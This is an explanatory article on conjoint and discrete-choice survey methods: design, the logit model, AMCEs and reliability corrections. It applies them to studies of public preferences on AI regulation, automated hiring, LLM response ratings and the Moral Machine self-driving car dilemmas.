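# Conjoint analysis and choice experiments for measuring public trade-offs on AI

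## How a choice experiment is designed and analysed

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that measures how much each feature matters when people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Market researchers developed it to study products, and political scientists now use it to study candidates, immigration and climate agreements. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* by Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reports an estimate that about 14,000 surveys a year use the method. Researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), asking people what rules developers should follow or whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

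In a *conjoint experiment*, the researcher randomly assigns the features of each option and asks people to judge the options. A *discrete-choice experiment* is a closely related design from economics that uses repeated choices to estimate a utility function, a formula that scores how attractive an option is based on its features. Both yield *stated preferences*, which the researcher infers from answers about hypothetical options rather than from real behaviour.

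### One choice task

Suppose a government plans to let an AI system decide applications for housing benefit, and a survey asks people which rules the system should work under. (The example is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to it below.)

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Safety first: a year of tests before use | Innovation first: use at once, fix faults later |
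| Human review | An official checks every refusal | No human check |
| Error rate | 10% of final decisions are wrong | 5% of final decisions are wrong |
| Supervisor | The developer's own auditors | A government agency |

Each row is an *attribute*, a feature that varies between options, and each entry is a *level*, one of the values the attribute can take. Each column is a *profile*, a complete option with a level for every attribute. The whole question is a *choice task*. This one is a *forced choice* because the respondent must pick A or B and cannot answer "neither" or "treat them equally". The respondent then sees several more pairs with fresh levels.

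If a plain questionnaire asked about safety, accuracy and human review one at a time, most people would presumably call all of them important. Their answers would do little to help an official who has to give up some of one to get more of another. Survey textbooks advise against asking about two subjects in one question, and Clayton and colleagues point out that this advice steers researchers away from the trade-offs that real decisions involve.

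Single questions also leave people to assume details that the question doesn't mention. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an experiment in which a news story featured either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant. Readers may have assumed that the two also differed in education, language and religion, so nobody could tell which difference affected their responses. "Safety-first AI" has the same problem if people take it to mean government control. If a separate row shows who supervises the AI, the researcher can measure the effects of safety and government control separately.

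Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, trace the idea behind choice experiments to Thurstone's 1931 work on whether indifference curves exist (lines joining bundles a person likes equally well). Mathematical psychologists developed a theory of joint measurement in the 1960s, and marketing researchers took it up in the early 1970s, at first mostly by having people rate whole products. The field then shifted towards having people choose between options, which is closer to how they buy and decide, as Brauner (2026) recounts in *From Prompts to Preferences*. The theory of choice came from economics, where McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, gave the statistical model that most discrete-choice work still starts from. Political scientists took up the method later. Hainmueller and his co-authors asked how much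 one could learn from such data without a model of how people decide, and their answer set the pattern for most later work in the discipline.

### Design decisions

The first step is to choose the attributes, and the survey cannot measure the weight people give to anything left out. Researchers disagree about how many attributes to include. Brauner limits his survey software to six, with two to four levels each, arguing that fatigue rises sharply beyond six. He also warns that people may look at only one or two rows of a table, and an attribute they ignored looks, in the results, like one they did not care about. Clayton and colleagues interpret the research as showing that extra attributes add little burden, and Hainmueller and colleagues used eight in a study of presidential candidates and nine in a study of immigrants. For AI oversight, the lower number seems safer because an audit regime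 is harder for most people to understand quickly than a candidate's age.

Levels need to be realistic and clear, and their range affects how much an attribute appears to matter. An error rate that runs from 5% to 50% will dominate every choice, while one that runs from 5% to 6% will look trivial. Wording can also lead respondents to infer one attribute from another. If the table above had omitted the word "final", respondents might have assumed that human review corrects some of the errors, and the measured value of review would have partly reflected their guess about accuracy.

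Some combinations make no sense. In the immigrant study, Hainmueller and his co-authors let only people from countries such as Iraq or Sudan claim to be fleeing persecution, and required some college education of doctors and research scientists. Such restrictions keep the profiles believable, but they also mean that the effect of having little schooling is defined only for immigrants in jobs that the design allows people with little schooling to hold. A researcher can instead keep the odd combinations and make them rare.

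Researchers must then decide which profiles to show. The example has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible profiles if the error rate can be 5%, 10% or 15%. The candidate study had 186,624, and its 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. The older practice is to use a computer to pick a small, balanced set of profiles that makes each answer as informative as possible. The analysis then often has to assume that attributes do not interact, for instance that human review is worth the same whatever the error rate. The alternative is to draw every level at random and rely on a large number of comparisons to balance them. *What Catches the Eye?*, a 2026 study of infographics, did this with a small sample. Its 65 respondents completed about 12 tasks each, or roughly 780 comparisons, so each of its 18 profiles appeared about 87 times. Random draws sometimes produce pairs in which one profile is better on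 every attribute. Respondents' choices between them reveal little about trade-offs, though someone who picks the worse profile may not be paying attention.

Giving each respondent more tasks costs less than recruiting more respondents, and five tasks per person is typical. Earlier tasks may affect answers to later ones, or people may tire, and researchers can check for this by comparing results task by task. In the immigrant study, the penalty for needing an interpreter ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across the five tasks, compared with 0.16 for all tasks together, and the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

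People can choose between profiles or rate each one on a scale, and many studies ask for both. Choosing resembles voting or buying, and it forces a trade-off. Ratings give more detail, such as whether a respondent dislikes both profiles. The two can give different results. In the candidate study, respondents rated candidates with an income of $5.1 million slightly lower than those with $32,000, yet chose them about as often. The ratings came right after the choice on the same screen, so the choice may have influenced them. Hainmueller and his co-authors suggest assigning respondents at random to one format or the other.

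An opt-out such as "neither" or "keep the present rules" makes sense where people could refuse in practice. Without one, a proposal can win most of its comparisons even though the public would rather have no AI system in the benefits office at all. A forced choice ensures that every task yields a comparison and that respondents can't avoid the hard ones. But it may also create the appearance of preferences that people don't hold, a dispute that also arises over the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars.

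That leaves the sample. A volunteer panel can show what moves volunteers; a claim about "the public" needs a sample that resembles the public. On size, 1,000 people with five tasks each would measure an effect of 12 percentage points, like the one worked out below, to within about two points either way. Among 100 of those people the margin is about six points, which is why comparisons between small groups so often disappoint. (Both figures treat one person's answers as independent. They are not quite, so the true margins are likely to be somewhat wider.)

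Researchers running online surveys can be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop when something becomes significant, which makes false findings more likely. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) offer wider confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. In their tests, the chance of stopping early frequently exceeded 50%, and the average reduction in sample size was often above 25%.

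### The utility model and rates of exchange

In McFadden's approach each option has a utility for the respondent, who picks the option with the most. The researcher sees only part of what goes into it, so the model adds a random term for the rest:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V(A) = b₁ × safety first + b₂ × human review + b₃ × error rate + b₄ × government agency

Here "safety first", "human review" and "government agency" equal 1 if the profile has that level and 0 if not, and the error rate is in percentage points. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing A over B takes the logit form:

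P(A) = exp V(A) / [exp V(A) + exp V(B)]

The computer then finds the coefficients b that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose b₂ is estimated at 0.6 and b₃ at −0.12. For two proposals that differ only in human review, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), so about 65% of choices go to the one with review.

The coefficients have no natural unit. If the random part of people's choices were twice as large, every b would shrink by half. Their ratio escapes this problem:

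0.6 / 0.12 = 5

In this model, human review is worth as much as a cut of five percentage points in the error rate. Proposal A in the task above has the official's check but makes five more mistakes per hundred decisions, so the two differences cancel exactly and the choice depends on the priority and the supervisor. Economists usually divide by the coefficient on money and call the result willingness to pay, as NYU Stern's lecture slides, *Multinomial Choice Models*, explain.

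A figure like "five points" is attractive to policymakers, but it depends on the assumption that the step from 5% to 10% error matters as much as the step from 10% to 15%. The ratio is also statistically awkward because its denominator is an estimate, and the ratio grows without limit as that estimate nears zero. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) show that this widely used calculation has a substantive problem with its standard errors.

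A researcher can relax the assumption that one set of coefficients fits everybody by adding respondents' characteristics, such as income, or by using software to sort respondents into groups with separate coefficients. Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model* treats the first method as part of the standard model. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the second with 829 people in four countries, who chose between AI systems that embodied different ethical principles. On average, respondents favoured privacy, fairness and transparency most, but the largest of the four groups, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, so an average rate of exchange would describe that group badly.

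### Marginal means and the AMCE

The political science approach asks for less. It starts from the *marginal mean*, the share of profiles with a given level that respondents chose, averaged over all other attributes:

MM(level) = chosen profiles with that level / all profiles shown with that level

Suppose that, in the housing-benefit survey, respondents choose 56% of the safety-first profiles and 44% of the innovation-first profiles. The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from one level to another. Written out in full:

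AMCE = sum over all z of p(z) × [P(chosen, given safety and z) − P(chosen, given innovation and z)]

The letter z stands for one combination of everything else in the task, meaning the profile's other attributes and the whole of the rival profile, and p(z) is the share of tasks in which that combination occurs. No survey could estimate each bracket separately. But if the survey draws the levels of each attribute independently, the sum reduces to a difference between two marginal means:

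AMCE = 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12

Moving a proposal from innovation first to safety first raises its chance of winning by 12 percentage points on average. That is smaller than the preference people show when the two priorities actually meet. With two equally likely levels, half of all pairs tie on this attribute: both proposals put safety first, or both put innovation first. In a tie the attribute cannot help either side, so safety-first profiles win exactly half of those contests. Their overall share is therefore

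0.56 = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.62

and safety wins 62% of the pairs that differ. Clayton and colleagues prefer to report figures of this second kind, with one row of data per choice. The older habit of entering each profile as its own row records every choice twice, as a win and as a loss, and then needs a correction to the standard errors. A reader who compares an AMCE from one study with a head-to-head share from another should check which is which. Neither number is the share of people who favour safety, a gap that matters for *aggregation*, the business of turning many people's preferences into one ranking or rule.

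According to Hainmueller and colleagues, the AMCE rests on three assumptions. A respondent's choice in one task must not depend on the other tasks. Whether a profile appears on the left or the right must not affect the choice. The attribute levels must be randomly assigned, which the design can guarantee. The method does not assume that people maximise utility or weigh every attribute, so it remains valid even if a respondent looks only at the error rate.

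The AMCE is an average over the profiles in the survey, so a different mix of profiles could give a different number. In the immigrant study, being a doctor instead of a janitor raised the probability of admission by 0.22 for immigrants with no plans to look for work, but by a statistically insignificant 0.07 for those who already had a contract. Hainmueller and his co-authors recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a good reason not to. One such reason would be to match the real-world mix, for example if hardly any AI systems on offer had an error rate of 15%.

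The difference between two AMCEs does not measure how much of one attribute people would give up for another. If human review has an AMCE of 0.15 and safety first has an AMCE of 0.12, the difference of 0.03 is a gap between two changes in probability. To work out how many extra errors people would accept to get an official's check, a researcher has to find the change in one attribute that exactly makes up for a change in the other. The gap also depends on the levels the researcher chose. If "safety first" had meant five years of tests instead of one, its AMCE might have been larger or smaller, even if people's values stayed the same.

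### Correcting for unreliable answers

The analysis described so far treats each answer as accurate. Clayton and colleagues tested this assumption in the March 2026 version of their paper. They repeated eight published conjoint studies from political science with new American respondents, and the original results held up well, with a median correlation of 0.9 between old and new estimates. They also measured *intra-respondent reliability*, which is how often a person gives the same answer when a choice task is repeated. After five tasks, respondents saw the first one again with the columns switched. On average they gave the same answer 77% of the time, with a range from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. None of the 9,472 respondents across the whole project reported noticing a repeat, and inattention explained little of the inconsistency.

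The correction treats each person as having a true preference for one profile in a pair and some probability, τ, of reporting the opposite. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

reliability = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

and solving for τ gives

τ = [1 − √(1 − 2(1 − reliability))] / 2

A reliability of 75% implies τ = (1 − √0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.15. About 15% of the answers are swapped.

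Random swaps do not cancel out in a choice between two options. They pull every share towards one half and every AMCE towards zero. To undo this, one divides:

corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

In the example, dividing the AMCE of 0.12 by 1 − 2τ, or 0.71, gives a corrected AMCE of about 0.17. The corrected marginal mean is (observed MM − τ) / (1 − 2τ), which raises safety's share from 62% to about 67% of the pairs that differ. Across the range of reliability in the eight studies, the corrected AMCE would lie between 0.15 and 0.18. The correction increases every AMCE in a survey by the same factor, so the order of the attributes does not change.

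The correction assumes that the error rate is unrelated to respondents' preferences, so people who favour safety make mistakes as often as people who favour innovation. It also assumes that errors in the two answers to the repeated task are independent. A respondent who misreads "final decisions" the same way both times would give matching answers and be wrongly counted as reliable.

The correction also makes a more basic assumption, that a changed answer is a mistake. This conflicts with the logit model, in which the random part of utility may simply have come out differently the second time. Clayton and colleagues accept that if people choose in this way and never swap, the correction should not be used. They think this unlikely in most surveys, citing experiments in which people break the rules of expected utility. More relevantly, random utility implies that people should change their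 answers more often when two profiles are nearly equal in appeal, yet they found that reliability in realistic surveys hardly varied with the content of the profiles. In one test with 48 different pairs, the pairs that were unreliable in one sample were mostly not the ones that were unreliable in the next (the correlation was 0.23, not significantly different from zero). This is evidence against random utility as the full explanation, though a test of 48 pairs could miss a modest pattern. Until the question is settled, it seems sensible to report both figures, 0.12 and 0.17.

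Comparisons between groups need more care because reliability varies between people, and was often lower among younger, male and non-white respondents. If one group answers more erratically, its preferences look weaker than they are, and a gap can appear between groups that have the same preferences. When Clayton and colleagues corrected several thousand such gaps in the eight studies, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. One study had found that men and women differed by four percentage points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the United States without authorisation. The correction reduced the difference to half a point, which was no longer significant.

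## What the public wants from AI rules and automated decisions

In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed each person nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. Each country's sample had at least 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender and education.

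### Safety over innovation, in most countries

Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its chance of winning by about 12 percentage points. Replacing firms with government raised it by about 3 points, as did replacing national rules with international ones. These are average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which need not match what most people want. Because the survey never showed two identical proposals, both proposals in a pair had the same value on any one attribute about 43% of the time instead of half. The effects therefore imply that safety proposals won about 61% of their pairings with innovation proposals, while government proposals won only 52% or 53% of their pairings with those involving firms.

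The gaps varied widely between countries. In the table, a minus sign means respondents leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Gap in percentage points | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
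| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents barely distinguished safety from innovation, and they preferred national rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting firms regulate themselves. Americans had no clear view on whether rules should be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg describe a modest preference for safety in India, but India's gap just misses significance, as China's does. (Both reach it if one drops the survey weights.)

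Careless answering might explain some of this, since random answers pull every effect towards zero. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed a demanding attention check, the lowest share of the seven countries. But careless answering can't explain the result in China, where 69% passed. Respondents there favoured government over firms by 10 points, the largest such gap in any of the countries, so they were evidently reading the proposals. They were also the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, and across the whole survey people who saw AI as a risk leaned further towards safety.

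The safety gap varied little by subject, at 12 points for both the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. The subject mattered more for the other two attributes. For the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government and firms, and they leaned most towards international rules for warfare, by 5 points.

The pooled preference for government deserves less confidence than the safety result. Lundgren and Tallberg put the three subjects in random order and found that this preference was 4 points stronger for the second subject a person saw, and 3 points stronger for the third, than for the first. Since the overall gap is only 3 points, the gap for the first subject was less than one point. The earlier questions seem to have strengthened the preference, which conflicts with the assumption that one choice task does not affect another. The safety gap did not change significantly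 with the order.

### Is policy out of step with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is "a systematic misalignment between dominant regulatory approaches and citizen preferences". They calculated the expected support for all eight combinations of the three attributes and matched some of them to existing policies. In their view, the most popular combination (safety, government, international) resembles the European Union's AI Act, and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) resembles the American approach. They did not register this analysis in advance.

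For the United States, the claim rests almost entirely on safety, which American respondents clearly favoured. Their preference for government was small, and they did not mind whether rules were international. The claim is weaker still for China, where respondents liked government rules made at the national level, which is roughly what they have. China's policy on national versus international rules therefore differs only from the seven-country average.

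A bigger problem is that no choice in the survey has a stated downside. The safety level mentions people and harms, while the innovation level does not mention anyone who would benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by introducing each subject with a balanced account of benefits and risks, but respondents never learned how much innovation they would lose or how much safety they would gain. They also could not choose to keep the present rules, so someone could pick the safety proposal every time and still think current law is strict enough.

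The misalignment also looks milder in the ratings. The pooled estimates imply an average rating of about 4.8 on the 7-point scale for the most popular combination and 4.5 for the least popular. Both are above the midpoint, so the average respondent mildly supported even the package that supposedly resembles American policy.

The evidence is better for a gap between the public and the kind of people who make policy. In an exploratory comparison, the safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of the three. Overall, the study is good evidence that people in most of these countries want regulators to emphasise safety when it competes with innovation in the abstract, but it does not reliably show whether they would prefer one actual law to another.

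### What job seekers want from automated hiring

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems differed in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out (human evaluation from the start), an appeal (human review after a rejection) and an independent bias audit.

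| Change to the hiring system | Effect on its chance of being chosen, in points | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | – |
| A human decides, instead of AI alone | 27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
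| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

Putting a human in charge of the decision affected choices about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified applicants. The bias audit mattered least, although New York City's hiring law requires one. That law also requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but the implementing rules do not require employers to provide one.

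The last column helps show why people want an appeal. If they want it only to reverse mistakes, its effect should have been well above the 15 points measured at the lowest error rate once wrongful rejections were three times as common. If they value a hearing for its own sake, for instance as a sign of respect, the effect need not rise.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect stayed the same, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real change. Wang and colleagues used an *equivalence test*, which requires evidence that any change is small. Before looking at the data, they decided to count a change of less than 5 points as negligible. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to reject a rise of 5 points or more and the other to reject a fall that large. A feature passes if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% interval for its change lies entirely between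 −5 and +5.

Appeal passed easily, and would have passed even with a limit of 3 points. The opt-out, the explanation and the audit also passed, but the audit's result means less because its whole effect was under 7 points, so a limit of 5 would allow most of that effect to vary with the error rate. Human involvement failed because its effect seemed to fall, from 28.5 points at 10% error to 23.9 at 30%. That drop was not significant in a logit model, and Wang and colleagues sensibly give it little weight.

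The test is evidence against the idea that job seekers want appeals only to correct wrongful rejections and trust the appeals to work, but it doesn't rule out other practical motives. As Wang and colleagues point out, applicants may think that an employer with a bad system will also run bad appeals. They would then expect more errors but have less faith that an appeal would correct them, and the two effects could cancel out. Rejected applicants may also want a second chance, whether or not the rejection was a mistake.

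Another possibility is that respondents counted the attractive features of each system without considering how they work together. The option to ask for a human evaluator had the same effect with and without a human decision-maker, although it should be worth less when a human already decides, especially if the AI only makes suggestions. If people were counting features, the value they placed on an appeal would not change as errors rose, whatever their reasons for wanting one.

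### How other studies compare

Lundgren and Tallberg did not say what innovation would bring, but *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) specified the economic consequences. The 2019 survey asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India which of two algorithms they would prohibit. A high risk of unemployment for people like the respondent made prohibition 15 points more likely in Germany, 11 in Britain and Chile, and 7 in China. In India, a "somewhat high" risk also added 7 points. The creation of new jobs made prohibition 7 to 14 points less likely, depending on the country. The safety gap in Lundgren and Tallberg's later survey might well have been smaller if it had said "new jobs" instead of "technological innovation".

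Ehret found that countries differed more over ethical features than over jobs. Collecting data without consent added 22 percentage points to the chance of prohibition in Germany and 14 in Britain, but 8 or 9 in India and China and nothing in Chile. Discrimination added 17 points in Germany and 10 in Britain, but had no significant effect in China or India. His samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country and came from volunteer panels, so these differences are rough estimates.

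Still, the broad pattern recurs in Carroll and colleagues' choice experiment on ethical principles, where Chinese respondents gave much less weight than the four-country average to privacy and to avoiding harm. Random answering could explain part of the gap, because it shrinks logit coefficients, and nearly all of China's were lower. But it should not by itself change the order of the principles, and privacy ranked first overall but fifth in China. Three studies with different wording thus all found weaker demand for protection from AI in China than in Western countries, so a quirk of translation is an unlikely explanation.

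People's priorities also depend on what the AI system is used for. Carroll and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to avoiding harm when the system was for medical treatment, and put fairness first when it assessed bank loans. "The public's priorities for AI" may therefore be too general a concept to measure.

*Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) asked people to judge decisions about others and varied performance at random. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, respondents often preferred a human decision-maker, though the preference could depend on performance and context. Job seekers' preference for humans is therefore unlikely to come only from having their own prospects at stake.

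Wang and colleagues cite a contrasting 2023 study by Yurrita and others, in which adding a human supervisor did not make an automated loan decision seem fairer. Wording may explain the difference, because the human in the loan study supervised the decision, while the human in the hiring study made it. The loan study also asked people to rate fairness rather than make a choice.

### How to judge such a study

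Missing attributes are the first thing to check for. The hiring survey did not describe the job, the pay or how long an appeal would take, and its safeguards had no downside for the applicant. An appeal that delays the result by two months might be worth much less than 15 points.

Respondents also guess at details they aren't given. One person may assume that "technology firms" means weak rules, while another assumes it means expert rules. If a system allows appeals, respondents may assume it makes fewer errors than its stated rate, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can ask respondents afterwards what they assumed.

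Some profiles are hard to believe. In one example from the hiring study, one system combines "AI decides alone" with a human option from the start and human review after rejection. The other has a human decision-maker and three times the error rate. Someone who doubts that a human would do so much worse may ignore the stated error rates. Rerunning the analysis without such pairs would show whether the results still hold.

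People may not act as they answer in surveys. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested this unusually well by comparing survey answers with real votes. Some Swiss municipalities had held referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, in which voters received short official descriptions of the applicants. The study gave survey respondents similar descriptions and compared the effect of each attribute with its effect in the referendums. Choices between two immigrants shown side by side came closest, with estimates that were on average within about 2 percentage points of the real effects.

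That result is encouraging, but the referendums closely resembled conjoint tasks, since voters also judged strangers from a short list of attributes. Few decisions about AI are like that. Job seekers, for example, rarely get to compare two employers' screening systems, and they may need the job anyway. In the hiring study, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85.

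### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

More direct evidence comes from people who used AI. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven qualities of AI responses, such as safety and factual accuracy, mattered to them. They then talked to language models and rated 29,347 responses. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, so the researchers could see which features people rated more highly in responses to the same question.

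Response length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings added about 2 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted about 2. Respondents rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to how they rated responses.

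Chen and colleagues show that whether people's stated priorities match their ratings of AI models depends on how researchers measure the models' qualities. When the researchers used features of the text, such as cautious phrases for safety, people who gave a quality high priority rewarded its supposed marker no more than anyone else did. When they used other participants' impressions of each model, people who gave a quality high priority did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

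These importance ratings did not require trade-offs, as a choice experiment would, and the associations do not establish causes. But the finding suggests a way to read the regulation survey, where "safety" is as abstract as it was in the list of priorities. Respondents' choices may reflect a wish for rules they would consider safe, without revealing much about whether they would consider a year of testing, a licence or a ban safe.

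### Language models as respondents

Surveying thousands of people is expensive, and some researchers hope to use language models instead. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tried this with six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. They gave each synthetic respondent the demographic details of a real person and showed it the same pairs of profiles.

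The models often closely estimated the overall popularity of individual levels, and sometimes got the direction of an effect right. They did poorly at predicting the size of effects, differences between groups and individual people's choices, and results varied between models. A researcher using them might correctly find that people prefer safety to innovation, but get both the 12-point gap and China's exception wrong.

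Hung and colleagues deliberately used five fairly cheap models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, rather than more advanced ones, so newer systems may do better. But the models' training data may have included the published results, so the researchers treat the agreement they found as an upper limit. None of the six studies was about AI. For a new question about AI policy, there would be no published answer in the training data and no human data to check a model's prediction against.

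## Measuring moral trade-offs: the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and it cannot save everyone. In one dilemma, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers, one of them a boy. Visitors saw both outcomes as pictures and clicked on the one they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site opened in June 2016, went viral and eventually ran in ten languages. Anyone who found it could take part, and the researchers did not recruit a sample.

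### How the site built its dilemmas

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, younger or older people, women or men, fit or large people, and higher or lower social status. The thirteenth used characters drawn at random from a cast of 20. The program also varied three circumstances: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians had a green light, a red light or no signal. The six contrasts and three circumstances make nine attributes, which give about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the random ones.

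For an age dilemma, the program drew one to five matched pairs, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. It put the younger member of each pair in one group and the older member in the other, so the groups had the same size and the same mix of sexes. For a dilemma about numbers, it made two identical groups and added up to four characters to one of them.

This method isolates each contrast, but it limits what the answers can show about trade-offs. A dilemma about numbers might set two men against two men and a doctor, but only the random dilemmas could set one child against two adults. The paper's supplement therefore treats each option as having four attributes: one contrast between characters and the three circumstances. The experiment measures how strongly people favour the young and how strongly they favour larger groups, but most of its data cannot show how many older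 people they would sacrifice to save one child.

### What respondents chose

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally. They also favoured women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They left the car on its course only 6 percentage points more often than they made it swerve. In the random dilemmas, a girl on her own was spared 15 percentage points more often than an adult on their own, and a criminal was spared less often than a dog.

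Awad and colleagues then calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar results. It produced three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

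The preference for sparing the young was weaker than average in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

Country results also followed known social differences. For instance, respondents from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, which seems fair for the broad clusters, but estimates for individual countries can be imprecise. If 101 people each finished one session, they would supply about 200 decisions on age, and the margin of error on an effect of 49 points would be about 12 points either way.

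### What an effect of 0.49 means

The reported effect for age is 0.49. It is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), here the difference between the younger and the older group's chance of being spared. Because a younger group always faced an older one in these dilemmas, the two chances add up to 1:

P(younger) − P(older) = 0.49

P(younger) + P(older) = 1

so P(younger) = 1.49 / 2 = 0.745

Respondents spared the younger group in about three choices out of four. The choices included adults compared with elderly people as well as children compared with adults, so the figure is not specific to children.

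If the site had drawn each group's age independently, the two groups would have been the same age in half the pairs, and the same preference would have given an effect of about 0.245. Awad and colleagues confirm in their supplement that adding pairs whose two groups are of the same type, with equal weight, should halve the effects for age, sex, fitness, status and species. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey allowed such ties, so its safety effect of 12.5 points would be about 0.22 on the Moral Machine's scale.

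The average also doesn't show how opinion is divided. An average of about 0.49 could mean that every respondent spares the young three times in four, or that 49% always spare the young while the other 51% ignore age. In the second case, a majority would want the car to ignore age.

Unreliable answers, by contrast, could make the measured effects too small. Clayton and colleagues propose a correction for inconsistent answers that uses a repeated task, but Moral Machine visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice. If visitors mistakenly chose the option they did not prefer 15% of the time, the corrected effect for age would be about 0.7.

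### The option to treat people equally

Visitors to the site could not answer that age or sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether offering that answer changed the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, and asked about one attribute at a time. A random half had to choose which group the car should kill, while the other half could also answer that the car should treat the two groups' lives equally.

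The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, but people answered differently when equal treatment was offered as a third option. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. About 80% also chose it when the choice was between children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

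The third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

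A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would consider only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other would also consider age, sex and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This result is weak evidence about age alone, because someone who wanted to protect children but not the rich had to accept or reject both criteria together.

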